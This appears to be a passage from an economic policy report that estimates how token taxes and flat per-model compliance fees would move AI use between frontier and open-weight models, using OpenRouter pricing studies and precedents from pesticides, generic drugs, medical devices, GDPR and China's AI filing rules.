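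Review can also favour the cheap model, because it catches mistakes. Suppose an uncaught mistake costs the deployer $5, and the frontier model makes a mistake in 2% of letters and the open-weight model in 10%. Without review, a letter costs an average of 30 cents with the frontier model and 52 cents with the open-weight one, including the cost of mistakes. If a reviewer catches every mistake and corrects it for a further $1, the averages become $2.22 and $2.12, so the deployer switches to the open-weight model. This happens even though, with the cost of mistakes left out, review makes the frontier model cheaper relative to the open-weight one, as the theorem requires.

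The review rule adds no cost if the deployer was already checking every letter. If it wasn't, the rule multiplies the cost of a letter written by an open-weight model by about a hundred, and many deployers would stop using AI for the work. For example, a letter worth 50 cents to the deployer would cost less than that to produce with either model before the rule, but more than that afterwards.

Some human oversight does not recur in this way. The European Commission's estimate for high-risk systems treated oversight as a yearly cost per system, which is closer to a per-deployment fee. Someone who watches a screen for problems may cost the same whether the system writes a thousand letters or a million. If a regulator allowed a second AI model to do the checking at 20 cents per million tokens, the illustrative prices would become $10.20 and $1.20. The relative price would fall only from 10 to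 8.5, so most of the effect in the letter example comes from the cost of the reviewer's time.

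## How readily buyers switch between cheap and frontier models

With a tax of 50 cents per million tokens, the frontier model would cost 7 times as much as the cheap one, down from 10 times. Only buyers who were close to indifferent between the two models would switch, so the amount of use that moves depends on how readily buyers substitute one for the other.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, a 1% fall in the frontier model's relative price raises the ratio of frontier tokens to open-weight tokens by about 2%. If σ is zero, buyers keep the same mix at any prices. When σ is constant, the ratio of tokens is

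QH/QL = A × (pH/pL)^−σ,

where A stands for everything besides price that attracts buyers to the frontier model.

The elasticity of substitution (σ) describes only the mix of models customers buy, so it doesn't show whether they switched models or dropped some work altogether. If σ is 1 and the frontier share of usage starts at 30%, the tax raises it to 38%. That would happen even if nobody switched and customers kept their spending on each model the same, in which case they would buy less of both.

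### Why a model's own-price elasticity is not enough

Most published estimates for AI are own-price elasticities, which measure how much use of a seller's service changes when its price rises by 1% and all other prices stay the same. They don't show where the lost customers go. When a host raises its price, the customers it loses may move to another host of the same model, another open-weight model or a frontier model, or they may stop using AI for the job. A flat charge also raises every price at once, so customers couldn't avoid it by switching hosts.

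*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known studies of how buyers respond to price, used daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter to compare hosts selling the same open model. A host whose price rose by 1% lost about 1.1% of its tokens. Across different models, without adjusting for quality, a 1% higher price went with only 0.55% fewer tokens, because better models tend to have both higher prices and more customers. Aubakirova and colleagues also compared models and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, which probably understates buyers' response to price for the same reason.

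Switching between two hosts of the same model should be easier than switching between models of different grades, so we might expect σ to be below 1.1. Part of the measured response is also automatic, because OpenRouter's software favours cheaper hosts when a customer hasn't chosen one. However, the estimate comes from day-to-day price differences, and firms may take months to change models, so σ could be higher over longer periods. Demirer and colleagues call their estimates preliminary and expect total use of AI to respond less to price than one host's sales do.

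### Closed models at several times the price

In 2025, many buyers paid far more for closed models that scored little better on tests. Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models using an index that combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. At the same score, an open model cost about 87% less than a closed one, which they round to 90%. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis repeat the 90% figure in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2026).

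Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied usage on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models processed about 80% of tokens and received 96% of revenue. They cost roughly six times as much as open models, which scored about 90% as well as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science. Some closed models were worse and more expensive than an open rival. Qwen 235B, an open model, answered 75% of the science questions correctly and cost 18 cents per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 67% correctly and cost $2. Buyers still used GPT-4.1 far more.

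Nagle and Yue also found that open models were used 63 to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and test scores. They present this as a correlation, and it was not statistically significant in some versions of their calculation.

These figures don't show how much buyers cared about price. Buyers used four times as many tokens from closed models as from open ones, at six times the price. The formula above fits this equally well with a σ of 1 and an A of 24, or a σ of 2 and an A of 144. Buyers may have had strong reasons to prefer closed models and still have been ready to change their mix when prices changed.

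The pattern has since reversed on OpenRouter. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models from the four leading American developers had 23% of OpenRouter traffic by July 2026. In November all closed models together had about a quarter of tokens, at roughly eight to ten times the open-weight price. Since summer 2025, the ratio of closed to open tokens has fallen from 4 to about a third, while the price of closed models has risen from about 6 to 9 times that of open ones. If the whole change in the token ratio were a response to price, σ would be about 6.

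That figure is much too high, because open-weight models also improved a great deal during the year. Use of closed models was still growing in July, so much of the change came from new work going to open-weight models rather than old work leaving closed ones. A flat charge might likewise affect new projects more than systems that already work.

### Substitution between open and closed models

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper from New York University's business school, is the only one of these studies to estimate substitution between the two groups directly. Lisk used weekly data on 53 models from August 2025 to February 2026. The prices of individual models hardly changed, so Lisk combined each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products and tracked the average price of each. This gave 20 products over 27 weeks.

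Lisk then fitted a nested logit, a standard model of demand in which products can be closer substitutes within a group than between groups. The groups were open and closed models. When a product's price rose by 10%, its own use fell by about 7.8%. Use of another product in the same group rose by about 1.3% on average, while use of a product in the other group rose by only about 0.08%.

The 0.08% figure understates how much substitution a flat charge would cause. It is small partly because each product has a small market share, so the customers who leave it are few compared with any rival's customers. A flat charge would raise the prices of all open-weight models together. In this kind of demand model, the response to a price rise across a whole group depends on the coefficient on price, which Lisk estimates at −0.21, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) between open and closed models is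 about 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.28.

Two simpler versions, which don't separate open from closed models, imply values of about 0.5 and 0.8. The preferred estimate also depends on how much AI use Lisk assumes happens outside OpenRouter. It falls to 0.12 if the whole market is two and a half times OpenRouter's size instead of twice, and the model breaks down if the market is three times OpenRouter's size.

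Lisk's measure of price can also fall when no developer has cut its prices. If customers move from an expensive Google flagship to a cheaper one, for example, the average price of the Google flagship product falls. Lisk tries to correct for this by using the number and quality of competing products to predict prices, but the correction fails if developers tend to launch models where they expect demand to grow.

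Evidence from new releases also suggests that buyers switch mostly within groups, though the groups are narrower. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter around three launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but use of DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o didn't visibly change. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly became more popular than the models Fradkin compared it with, but none of them lost use, so it seems to have attracted new work.

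Another launch was a closer test of price. In August 2025 xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model that was free in Roo Code, a popular programming tool. It gained a very large share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week, yet Demirer and colleagues found no change in Claude Sonnet 4's usage trend. Claude Sonnet 4 was perhaps the leading coding model at the time, and programmers paying for it apparently didn't leave it for a free model. But xAI also made deals with coding tools to promote Grok, so price wasn't the only thing that changed.

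### The GPT-5.6 discounts

OpenAI's price cuts in summer 2026 were much larger than anything in Lisk's data. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes: Luna (the cheapest), Terra, and Sol (the most capable). From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter's customers could buy Luna and Terra at half price. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its own list prices, by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) gives Luna's new price as 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. With both reductions, OpenRouter's customers paid 90% less for Luna and 60% less for Terra.

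OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use during the discount with daily use in the 19 days before it. Tokens rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which was still at full price. These figures imply own-price elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra. All three models had launched on 9 July, so some of the increase may have come from customers discovering them, but Sol's slow growth suggests price was the main cause.

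Luna and Terra's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Other companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points and other OpenAI models lost 1.9, so about three-quarters of the gain came from outside OpenAI. But other companies' models had started with about 93% of all tokens, so they lost only about 6% of their share, while OpenAI's other models lost about 30% of theirs. Existing OpenAI customers were therefore much more likely than other companies' customers to switch to the new models, as Anthropic's had been when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out.

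A model can lose share without losing use. Total token use grew during the discount, and other companies' models together processed slightly more tokens than before, although use of Anthropic's models declined. Some of the work on Luna and Terra may have been new rather than moved from other models. OpenRouter grouped all the competitors together, so its figures don't show how much share came from open-weight models and how much from other closed ones.

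The episode does show that many of OpenRouter's customers can redirect work within days when the price is low enough. More than 100,000 of them used Luna or Terra during the discount. A token tax would probably cause less switching, because it would raise the price of every cheap model. Someone using DeepSeek couldn't avoid it by moving to Qwen, whereas during the discount a customer could move to Luna from any of several hundred models whose prices hadn't changed.

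A discount that lasts 19 days also can't show how buyers would respond to a permanent change in price. Some may have run large jobs early, which would make the long-term response look larger than it is. Others may have ignored the offer because less than three weeks of savings didn't justify rebuilding a system, which would make the long-term response look too small. The Chicago cigarette data also suggested that short-term and long-term responses differ.

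Use after the discount is even harder to interpret. About 32% of the customers who had used Luna or Terra were still using them in the following six days, and 18% used them at least as much as before. But they were still paying less than the original price because OpenAI's list-price cuts remained, which left Luna 80% cheaper than at its launch. The end of the discount doubled the price of both models, yet their average daily use was 38% higher than during the discount. In a post on X, OpenRouter (2026) attributed this "mostly" to "a few whales", meaning very large customers, so a handful of accounts can evidently outweigh the response of thousands of others.

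### How many models buyers use

A firm that already uses both a cheap model and a frontier model can respond to a tax by shifting work between them. A firm that uses only one has to test and approve another before it can switch, which is worthwhile only above a certain volume of work.

Most firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud service relied on one model. Demirer and colleagues found that the share using several in the same month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still did more than 90% of their work on a single model, which suggests they were trying out the others. Azure customers mainly used OpenAI's models because Azure offered few other popular ones, so these figures are better evidence of firms' habits than of how they choose between open and closed models.

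OpenRouter's customers spread their use more widely. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, report that the average account used more than five models between January 2024 and April 2026, and that 70% of accounts used at least two providers. The first figure overstates how much customers mix models, because it covers more than two years and counts each version separately. An account that upgraded four times would count as using five models even if it never used two at once. Fradkin found that the programming tools Cline and Roo Code and two chat apps each used a mix of models in the same week, but each app's users may have chosen different models.

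Large companies seem to change supplier less often. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a finding that only 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Individuals find it much easier to use several providers. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82% of 170 people surveyed used at least two AI chat assistants, but they could open a second chatbot without rewriting any software.

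Routing programs could make firms more responsive to price. A router sends each request to a cheap or an expensive model depending on how difficult it looks, so a firm could respond to a tax by changing one setting. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that one such program, RouteLLM, reduced costs by 85% on one test and 45% on another. But the firm still has to review each supplier's security and reconcile its bills, which a router doesn't help with.

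### Reasons other than price

Nagle and Yue list possible reasons why buyers stayed with closed models, including the cost of changing systems, legal protection, security, brand reputation and qualities that tests don't measure. They couldn't measure how much each reason mattered. Some of these reasons make buyers less likely to respond to any change in price, while others make particular buyers choose a model regardless of price.

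The cost of changing systems is the easiest to quantify. In the earlier case, the open-weight model needs eight times as many tokens as the frontier model. With the 50-cent tax, a task costs $12 on the open-weight model and $10.50 on the frontier one, so switching saves $1.50 per task. A deployer that has to spend $60,000 on rewriting its instructions, adapting its software and testing the results needs 40,000 tasks to recover the money. At 5,000 tasks a year, that would take eight years, and the deployer would probably have replaced both models long before then.

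Reliability matters most to deployers whose customers are waiting for an answer. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts of the same open-weight model differ considerably in speed, error handling and the length of text they accept. In Demirer and colleagues' data, 14% of hosts took more than five times as long to start answering as the fastest host of the same model. A deployer may pay extra for a frontier model to avoid comparing twenty hosts.

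Buyers' concerns about their data can favour either kind of model. A hospital that must keep patients' records on its own computers can't use a frontier model, so no change in token prices would lead it to switch. Other buyers avoid open-weight models from China because they worry about where their data will go. Nagle and Yue have met organisations that believed foreigners could intercept their questions even when the organisations ran the model themselves. A buyer who learned that this belief was mistaken might become more sensitive to price.

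Legal risk usually favours the established developer. If a model causes harm, a large supplier can offer a contract, a legal department and somebody to hold responsible, while a small host may offer little. For a bank, that protection could easily be worth more than the difference in token prices. Managers may also choose a well-known supplier to avoid blame.

### Predicting the new share

The effect of the 50-cent tax on the frontier model's share of tokens can be predicted from the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the frontier model starts with 30% of tokens, the ratio of frontier to open-weight tokens is 30/70, or 0.43. When the frontier model's relative price falls from 10 to 7, this ratio rises by a factor of (10/7)^σ. With a σ of 1, the ratio rises to 0.61 and the frontier share to 38% (0.61/1.61).

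The last column of the table uses OpenRouter's November prices, which are much lower. At those prices, the same tax lowers the relative price from 10 to about 1.8.

| Elasticity of substitution | Frontier share if the relative price falls from 10 to 7 | Frontier share if it falls from 10 to 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 50% |
| 1 | 38% | 70% |
| 2 | 47% | 93% |

An elasticity of 0.5 seems the most plausible of these values for the first year or so, and would mean a shift of about four percentage points at the illustrative prices. It lies between Lisk's preferred estimate of 0.2 and the larger responses to OpenAI's discounts, which probably overstate the effect of a tax. An elasticity of 1 is possible if firms have time to rebuild their systems or if routers become common. An elasticity of 2 would require buyers to respond about as strongly to a price rise across all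 cheap models as they did to the discount on Terra alone.

The evidence for a σ of 0.5 is weak and doesn't rule out 0.2 or 2. Only Lisk estimated substitution between open and closed models, and none of these studies estimated it between frontier and cheap ones. The two divisions differ because Luna is both closed and cheap. Lisk's data also end before open-weight models overtook closed ones on OpenRouter. Buyers on OpenRouter can change models more easily than most, so σ may be lower elsewhere. The last column of the table is the least certain, because a tax of ten times the price of an open-weight model would be far outside the range of the data, and many buyers would probably give up the work instead of switching.

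## What flat product fees did in other industries and in China

Governments have charged other industries by the product, factory or company for decades, so we can test the predictions about per-model fees against what happened there. If the theory of exit under a fixed fee is right, these charges should have removed products that earned little and raised prices mainly where few sellers remained. Most of the evidence is about withdrawals. Unlike the cigarette and petrol studies, little of it covers whether buyers moved to a more expensive grade.

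### A small fee on American pesticides

An American company needs a registration from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each pesticide product it sells. In October 1988 Congress introduced an annual fee for keeping a registration. In 1989 a company paid $425 for each of its first 50 registrations, $100 for each one after that up to 200, and nothing for the rest.

About 43% of pesticide registrations disappeared within a year. *Politics and economics of maintaining pesticide registrations* (Fagerstone, Bullard and Ramey, 1990) reports that companies had held 44,000 to 45,000 registrations and that about 19,300 were gone by October 1989. Companies gave up half of those because of the fee, and the EPA cancelled the other half after companies failed to respond to the request for payment. Of the roughly 600 active ingredients in use, 124 were lost too. Counts by Congress's audit agency,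 the GAO, also suggest a large fall. It counted 35,000 to 40,000 registered products in May 1989 (GAO, 1989) and about 25,000 later.

A product with a 10% margin needs sales of only $4,250 a year to cover a $425 fee, so most of the lost products can't have been selling much. The best evidence for this is from a few years later. EPA's *Cancellation of Pesticides for Non-Payment of 1994 Registration Maintenance Fees* (1994) lists about 1,480 registrations that companies had left unpaid that year. More than 80% of the unpaid national registrations were for products that nobody was making any more. All but five of the rest contained active ingredients still available in other products. The EPA didn't publish the same breakdown for 1989, but the first round of cancellations probably removed at least as many discontinued products, since companies had never had to pay an annual fee to keep them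 registered.

After that, the losses were small. Companies paid for about 94% of national registrations in 1994 and about 95% in 2002, when the EPA cancelled 914 registrations of all kinds, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2002).

A listing fee of a few hundred dollars per AI model would probably have a similar effect. It would remove many little-used models from Hugging Face but hardly change total use. The number of models withdrawn is therefore a poor measure of how much a fee harms buyers.

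### The cost of new safety data

The 1988 amendments also required companies to supply modern safety data on older pesticides. Fagerstone and colleagues estimated that this would cost at least $53,000 for a product used indoors and away from food, such as rat poison, and about $670,000 for one used outdoors on land that doesn't grow food. These costs are closer to a $1 million AI audit than the $425 annual fee is.

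They also removed products that people were using. The manufacturer Mobay sold methiocarb as an insecticide and slug killer, but farmers also used it to keep birds off blueberries and cherries. Mobay would have needed about $2.6 million of studies to keep the food uses, and it dropped them. In an incomplete survey from 1989, companies expected to drop every crop use for 31 of the 194 ingredients that the EPA had reviewed first, and some crop uses for another 44. The lawyers Ferguson and Gray had predicted in *1988 FIFRA Amendments* (1989) that companies would abandon some useful older products.

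Fagerstone and colleagues worked for the US Department of Agriculture, which held pesticide registrations and had to pay for some of the studies, so they had an interest in cheaper rules. Their examples are still specific enough to be useful, but they didn't measure what happened to the prices of the remaining pesticides or whether farmers bought more expensive ones.

In one of those examples, sellers shared a fixed cost. Farmers used strychnine against gophers, and about 200,000 ounces sold each year at roughly $2 an ounce. No single manufacturer could afford the 31 studies the EPA wanted, which cost about $275,000 in total. More than 20 companies and government agencies formed a consortium. Each member paid $2,000 at the start and $1,000 a year for three years, and the consortium raised the rest through a charge on each ounce sold.

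So a fixed cost became partly a per-unit charge, as it would if the hosts of an open-weight model split the cost of an audit in proportion to their sales. Spread over four years of sales at the old volume, the strychnine studies would have cost about 34 cents an ounce, or 17% of the price. The true figure was probably higher, because a court had banned above-ground uses of strychnine in 1988, reducing sales.

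Another product survived because a public agency wanted it. Ranchers put collars containing the poison 1080 on sheep to kill the coyotes that attack them. The collars used less than a pound of the poison a year. The Department of Agriculture agreed to pay about $16,000 for 11 studies, and no commercial seller could have recovered that cost from such small sales. A government could likewise pay to audit a little-used AI model, such as one that translates a rare language for its courts.

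### Fees that rise as products leave

Congress wanted the pesticide fee to raise $14 million a year, so when many companies cancelled registrations, the EPA had to collect the money from the remaining products. The table applies the 1989 and 1990 fee schedules that Fagerstone and colleagues describe to companies of different sizes.

| Registrations held | Total fee in 1989 | Total fee in 1990 | Fee per registration in 1990 |
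|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $425 | $650 | $650 |
| 16 | $6,800 | $20,000 | $1,250 |
| 50 | $21,250 | $20,000 | $400 |
| 200 | $36,250 | $35,000 | $175 |

The bill for a company with 16 products almost tripled, while the bill for a company with 200 products fell slightly. Because each company's bill was capped, small and medium-sized firms bore nearly all of the increase.

Both features have lasted. The 2026 fee is $4,875 per product, and the agency has to raise an average of $42 million a year, according to EPA (2025). After inflation, the 2026 fee is roughly four times the 1989 fee. EPA's *PRIA 5* (2025) lists a cap of $184,800 on the total for a small business with 67 or more products, so one with 200 would pay $924 for each. The smallest companies get 25% off, but only on their first product.

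An AI regulator that had to cover a fixed budget would face the same problem. If it needed $15 million from the 1,500 or so mainline open models, it would charge $10,000 each. If half of those models left, it would have to charge $20,000, and some of the remaining developers would leave too. A regulator that charged only for the work of checking each model would avoid this, because its costs would fall when models left.

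The pesticide rules also include a safeguard for products with few users. Congress let the EPA waive the fee for minor farm uses, and in 1994 the agency did so for 42 registrations. It gave users of another 11 products 90 days either to persuade the manufacturer to continue or to find another company to take over. A takeover would be simpler for an open-weight model, since any willing company could already have the weights.

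In 1994, a company could usually keep selling its stock of a cancelled pesticide until the next fee was due, and shops could sell what they had until it ran out. Downloaded model weights don't run out, so a fee that removes a model from regulated hosts doesn't end its use.

### Generic drugs and the size of the company

Generic drugs are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. In 2012 Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to collect about $300 million a year from generic drug makers in return for faster reviews. The first set of fees applied to applications and factories, but not to drugs already approved.

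Large companies therefore paid little for each drug they sold. *Economic Impacts of the Generic Drug User Fee Act Fee Structure* reports that the ten largest held nearly half of all approvals but paid about 14% of the factory fees. Other companies paid about six times as much per approval. A large company can make dozens of drugs in one factory, but a small one may need a factory for just two or three. An annual fee on each AI host would similarly favour a cloud company that sells 300 models over a specialist that sells three.

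Berndt, Conti and Murphy (2018), in *The generic drug user fee amendments*, argue that the fees made it harder to enter the market and favoured companies with many products. Congress changed the fee structure in 2017, partly for this reason. *The geography of prescription pharmaceuticals supplied to the USA* explains that the new annual fees depend on how many approvals a company owns. In the 2018 fiscal year, a company with 20 or more approvals owed about $1.59 million. One with six to 19 owed 40% of that, and one with five or fewer owed 10%.

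| Approvals held | Annual fee | Fee per approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $159,000 | $159,000 |
| 5 | $159,000 | $32,000 |
| 6 | $636,000 | $106,000 |
| 20 | $1,590,000 | $80,000 |
| 200 | $1,590,000 | $8,000 |

Scaling the fee to the company's size helped small firms, but a company with one drug still pays about 20 times as much per approval as a company with 200. A company that goes from five approvals to six pays an extra $477,000 a year. According to a presentation published by the FDA, the median product's revenue was $100,000 to $150,000 a quarter, or $400,000 to $600,000 a year, so the extra fee could equal a full year's revenue from a typical product. For a company with only one such drug, the lowest fee would take 27 to 40% of revenue.

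The same presentation shows more manufacturers leaving and fewer entering after the fees began in late 2012, but exits had already risen in 2008. About 1.5% of manufacturers left in each period between 2004 and 2007, compared with 2 to 2.6% from 2008 onwards. The presenters mention mergers and the many patents that expired in 2011 and 2012 as likely influences. The fees may have sped up an existing trend, but these counts can't show by how much.

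Policy & Medicine's *New Research Published on Generic Competition* summarises a study, also by Berndt, Conti and Murphy, in which generic prices rose as entry slowed and the number of competitors fell. The number of competitors began to fall after 2007, before the fees were introduced, so the fees can't have started the decline. Still, the study is consistent with the prediction that a fixed charge on hosts of open-weight models would raise prices by reducing the number of sellers.

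That effect might not last as long in AI. A company that wants to start making a generic drug after its price rises needs an approved application and a suitable factory, which can take years. If the price of a popular open-weight model rises, another host can download it and start selling access within days. A rule requiring each host to get its own approval would remove much of this difference.

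Generic drugs provide little evidence about whether flat fees move buyers to more expensive products. A patient whose generic disappears may go back to the original brand, but an insurer may refuse to pay for it, or a doctor may choose a different generic. Patients use drugs that doctors choose and insurers pay for, whereas an AI deployer usually chooses, pays for and uses the model itself.

Ghana made the opposite change in January 2020, when its drug regulator cut the fee for a generic by 80%, to $240 a year, and began charging 0.8% of the value of imports. The number of products it approved rose from 177 in 2019 to 362 in 2021, and *Evaluation of the Food and Drugs Authority, Ghana Regulatory Review Process* attributes this mainly to the lower fee. The study doesn't compare Ghana with a country that kept its fees, so faster reviews or growing demand may also have contributed.

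The change favoured products with small sales. The old fee must have been $1,200, so a generic importer saved $960 but owed $8 on every $1,000 of imports. An importer paid less overall if it brought in less than $120,000 of the drug a year. An AI regulator could do the same by charging developers a small flat fee and a percentage of revenue. Developers of popular models would then pay for most of the system, and relative prices would stay about the same if sellers passed on the percentage.

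### Medical devices in the European Union

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires makers of all but the simplest devices to get a certificate from a notified body, a testing organisation authorised by a national government. Even a device that surgeons have used for decades needs a new certificate, often with new clinical evidence. Makers of existing devices originally had until May 2024 to get one. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, because the notified bodies couldn't keep up and legislators feared shortages.

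Certification is close to a flat cost per product. If a certificate costs €200,000 and lasts five years, it adds €1 per unit for a device that sells 40,000 units a year and €400 per unit for one that sells 100. The second device might be a catheter for newborn babies with a rare heart defect. If its maker withdraws it, surgeons may be unable to buy a better one even at a higher price, and may have to adapt one made for older children.

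The widely quoted figures on withdrawals come from surveys by manufacturers' associations. They are weak evidence because the companies that responded wanted longer deadlines and lighter rules, and a company that plans to drop a product may not do so. Companies also routinely replace old devices, so a fair estimate would subtract the withdrawals that would have happened anyway. The EU's decision to extend the deadlines is better evidence that the risk of shortages was real, though it doesn't show how many devices might have been withdrawn.

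The EU tightened its rules after scandals over faulty breast implants and hip replacements, and some of the withdrawn devices may be better off the market if they can't pass a modern safety test. The same is true of an AI model that is withdrawn because it would fail an audit, but not of one that would pass if its developer could afford the audit.

An AI regulator could also create queues by accident. If only a few organisations could audit models and each audit took four months, a developer might wait a year for a place. A year's delay matters more for a language model than for a catheter, because newer models would overtake it before it could be sold. A large developer could reserve auditors in advance, as it does with chips, but a small one probably couldn't.

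EU guidance from 2024 is more flexible about clinical evidence for "orphan" devices, which treat conditions affecting no more than 12,000 people in the EU each year. The test is how many people need the product, not how large the company is. A similar test for AI would cover a model for a rare language even if Alibaba had made it, whereas a waiver based on company revenue would not.

### Apps under Europe's data protection law

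The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018, required app developers to get users' permission before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let them see, correct and erase it. Part of the cost was fixed, since a developer had to rewrite its software whether it had a hundred users or a million, but the loss of advertising revenue grew with the number of users.

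*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. This is the closest of the four industry cases to a causal study, because it compares the same market shortly before and after the law took effect. The estimate still depends on nothing else in the store, including Google's own rules, having changed much at that time.

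The loss of new apps may matter more than the departure of existing ones. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the entry of new apps fell by 47% and the number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%.

If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, these two figures would be very different. Suppose developers plan 1,000 apps, 50 of which would become popular, and a new cost makes them abandon 470. With perfect foresight, they would abandon only the weak ones, and all 50 hits would still appear. With no foresight, they would lose 47% of the hits, leaving about 27. A 40% fall in hits leaves 30, which is much closer to the result with no foresight.

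This weakens the reassuring argument that developers of popular AI models can easily afford a flat fee, because they have to pay it before they know whether a model will be popular. The concern applies most directly to fine-tuned models, which, like apps, are cheap to make and hard to judge before people try them. The developer of a large open-weight flagship has already spent millions on training and tested the model on many benchmarks, so it has a better idea of how good the model is and is less likely to cancel the release over a fee.

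Janßen and colleagues also modelled what users want and when developers enter the market. They estimate that, in the long run, the GDPR reduces both total app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. These results are simulated and leave out the value of better privacy. Most apps are free, so users generally had no more expensive grade to move to. On this estimate, they ended up with fewer apps and used apps less.

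The AI equivalent would be a fee that raises the frontier share of use by shrinking total use. But many small language models do roughly the same things, whereas a new app often does something that no other app does, so losing half of the small models would probably reduce total use by much less than a third.

### China's filing system

China is the closest precedent within the AI industry. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must complete a filing with its local internet regulator if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most general chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China keeps the national list of filings.

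The provider submits a security assessment along with its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The technical standard for the assessment requires at least 2,000 test questions on topics such as political content, discrimination and privacy. When the model is tested on a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. Most of this work is the same for a service with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million.

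Services that call a model that has already been filed only need to register with a local office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Live products must also display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

The number of filings has grown quickly. Cui (2025) gives the early totals in China Daily, and CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, reports the March 2025 figure in *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025). The year-end figure comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the last figure comes from Digital Policy Alert.

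| Date | Services filed so far |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| March 2025 | 346 |
| July 2025 | over 490 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| February 2026 | 796 |

The lighter procedure, in which a Chinese product relies on an assessment that somebody else has done, has grown faster still. By the end of 2024, 105 services had registered this way, about a quarter of all those that had completed either procedure. Another 330 registered in 2025, compared with 446 new filings. In the first two months of 2026, there were 46 registrations and 48 filings.

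Under this arrangement, one audit serves many sellers. If a full filing cost $200,000 and a registration $20,000, approving ten apps built on one model would cost $400,000, compared with $2 million if each app needed its own full filing. The arrangement also gives app developers a reason to choose a model that has already been filed, whether that model is cheap or expensive. A company that trains its own small model for the public doesn't get this saving.

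Filing mostly takes staff time, testing and waiting, and the authorities don't publish a typical cost. If each filing cost $100,000, all 796 would come to about $80 million, less than 1% of the combined annualised revenue of the main Chinese model businesses. That would be a small burden on the industry, but $100,000 could still be a heavy one for a start-up. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* warns that the regulator may take down public services that haven't filed, and that app stores have to check compliance before listing a service. AI companion services also need a security assessment once they reach a threshold such as a million registered users.

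Chinese developers have nevertheless become the leading publishers of cheap open-weight models, and DeepSeek is among the companies that have filed. But the filing requirement applies to services offered to the public, not to model weights, so this success doesn't show that a flat compliance cost is harmless or helpful to open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model for download without offering a chatbot in China doesn't have to file, and neither does a business that uses the model internally. An American host that sells access to DeepSeek's model has no obligations to the Chinese regulator, so the growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter and Vercel took place largely outside the filing system.

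Chinese buyers don't face the choice between American frontier models and cheap open-weight ones, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China. The share of open-weight models on American platforms would be the same whether the filing rules pushed Chinese users strongly towards the best domestic models or had no such effect. American limits on chip exports, fierce price competition in China and the wish to win foreign users have probably all influenced Chinese developers' decision to publish weights.

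The filings show that hundreds have completed the security assessment required for each public service, which rules out the extreme prediction that only a handful of large companies would be able to offer one. But the list contains only those that succeeded. It doesn't include any start-up that gave up in 2024 after reading the requirements, just as the listings in Google's store don't include apps that developers decided not to build after 2018. Janßen and colleagues could estimate the loss of apps because they had two years of data from before the law. China's rules arrived within nine months of ChatGPT's release, so there was hardly an earlier market to compare with.
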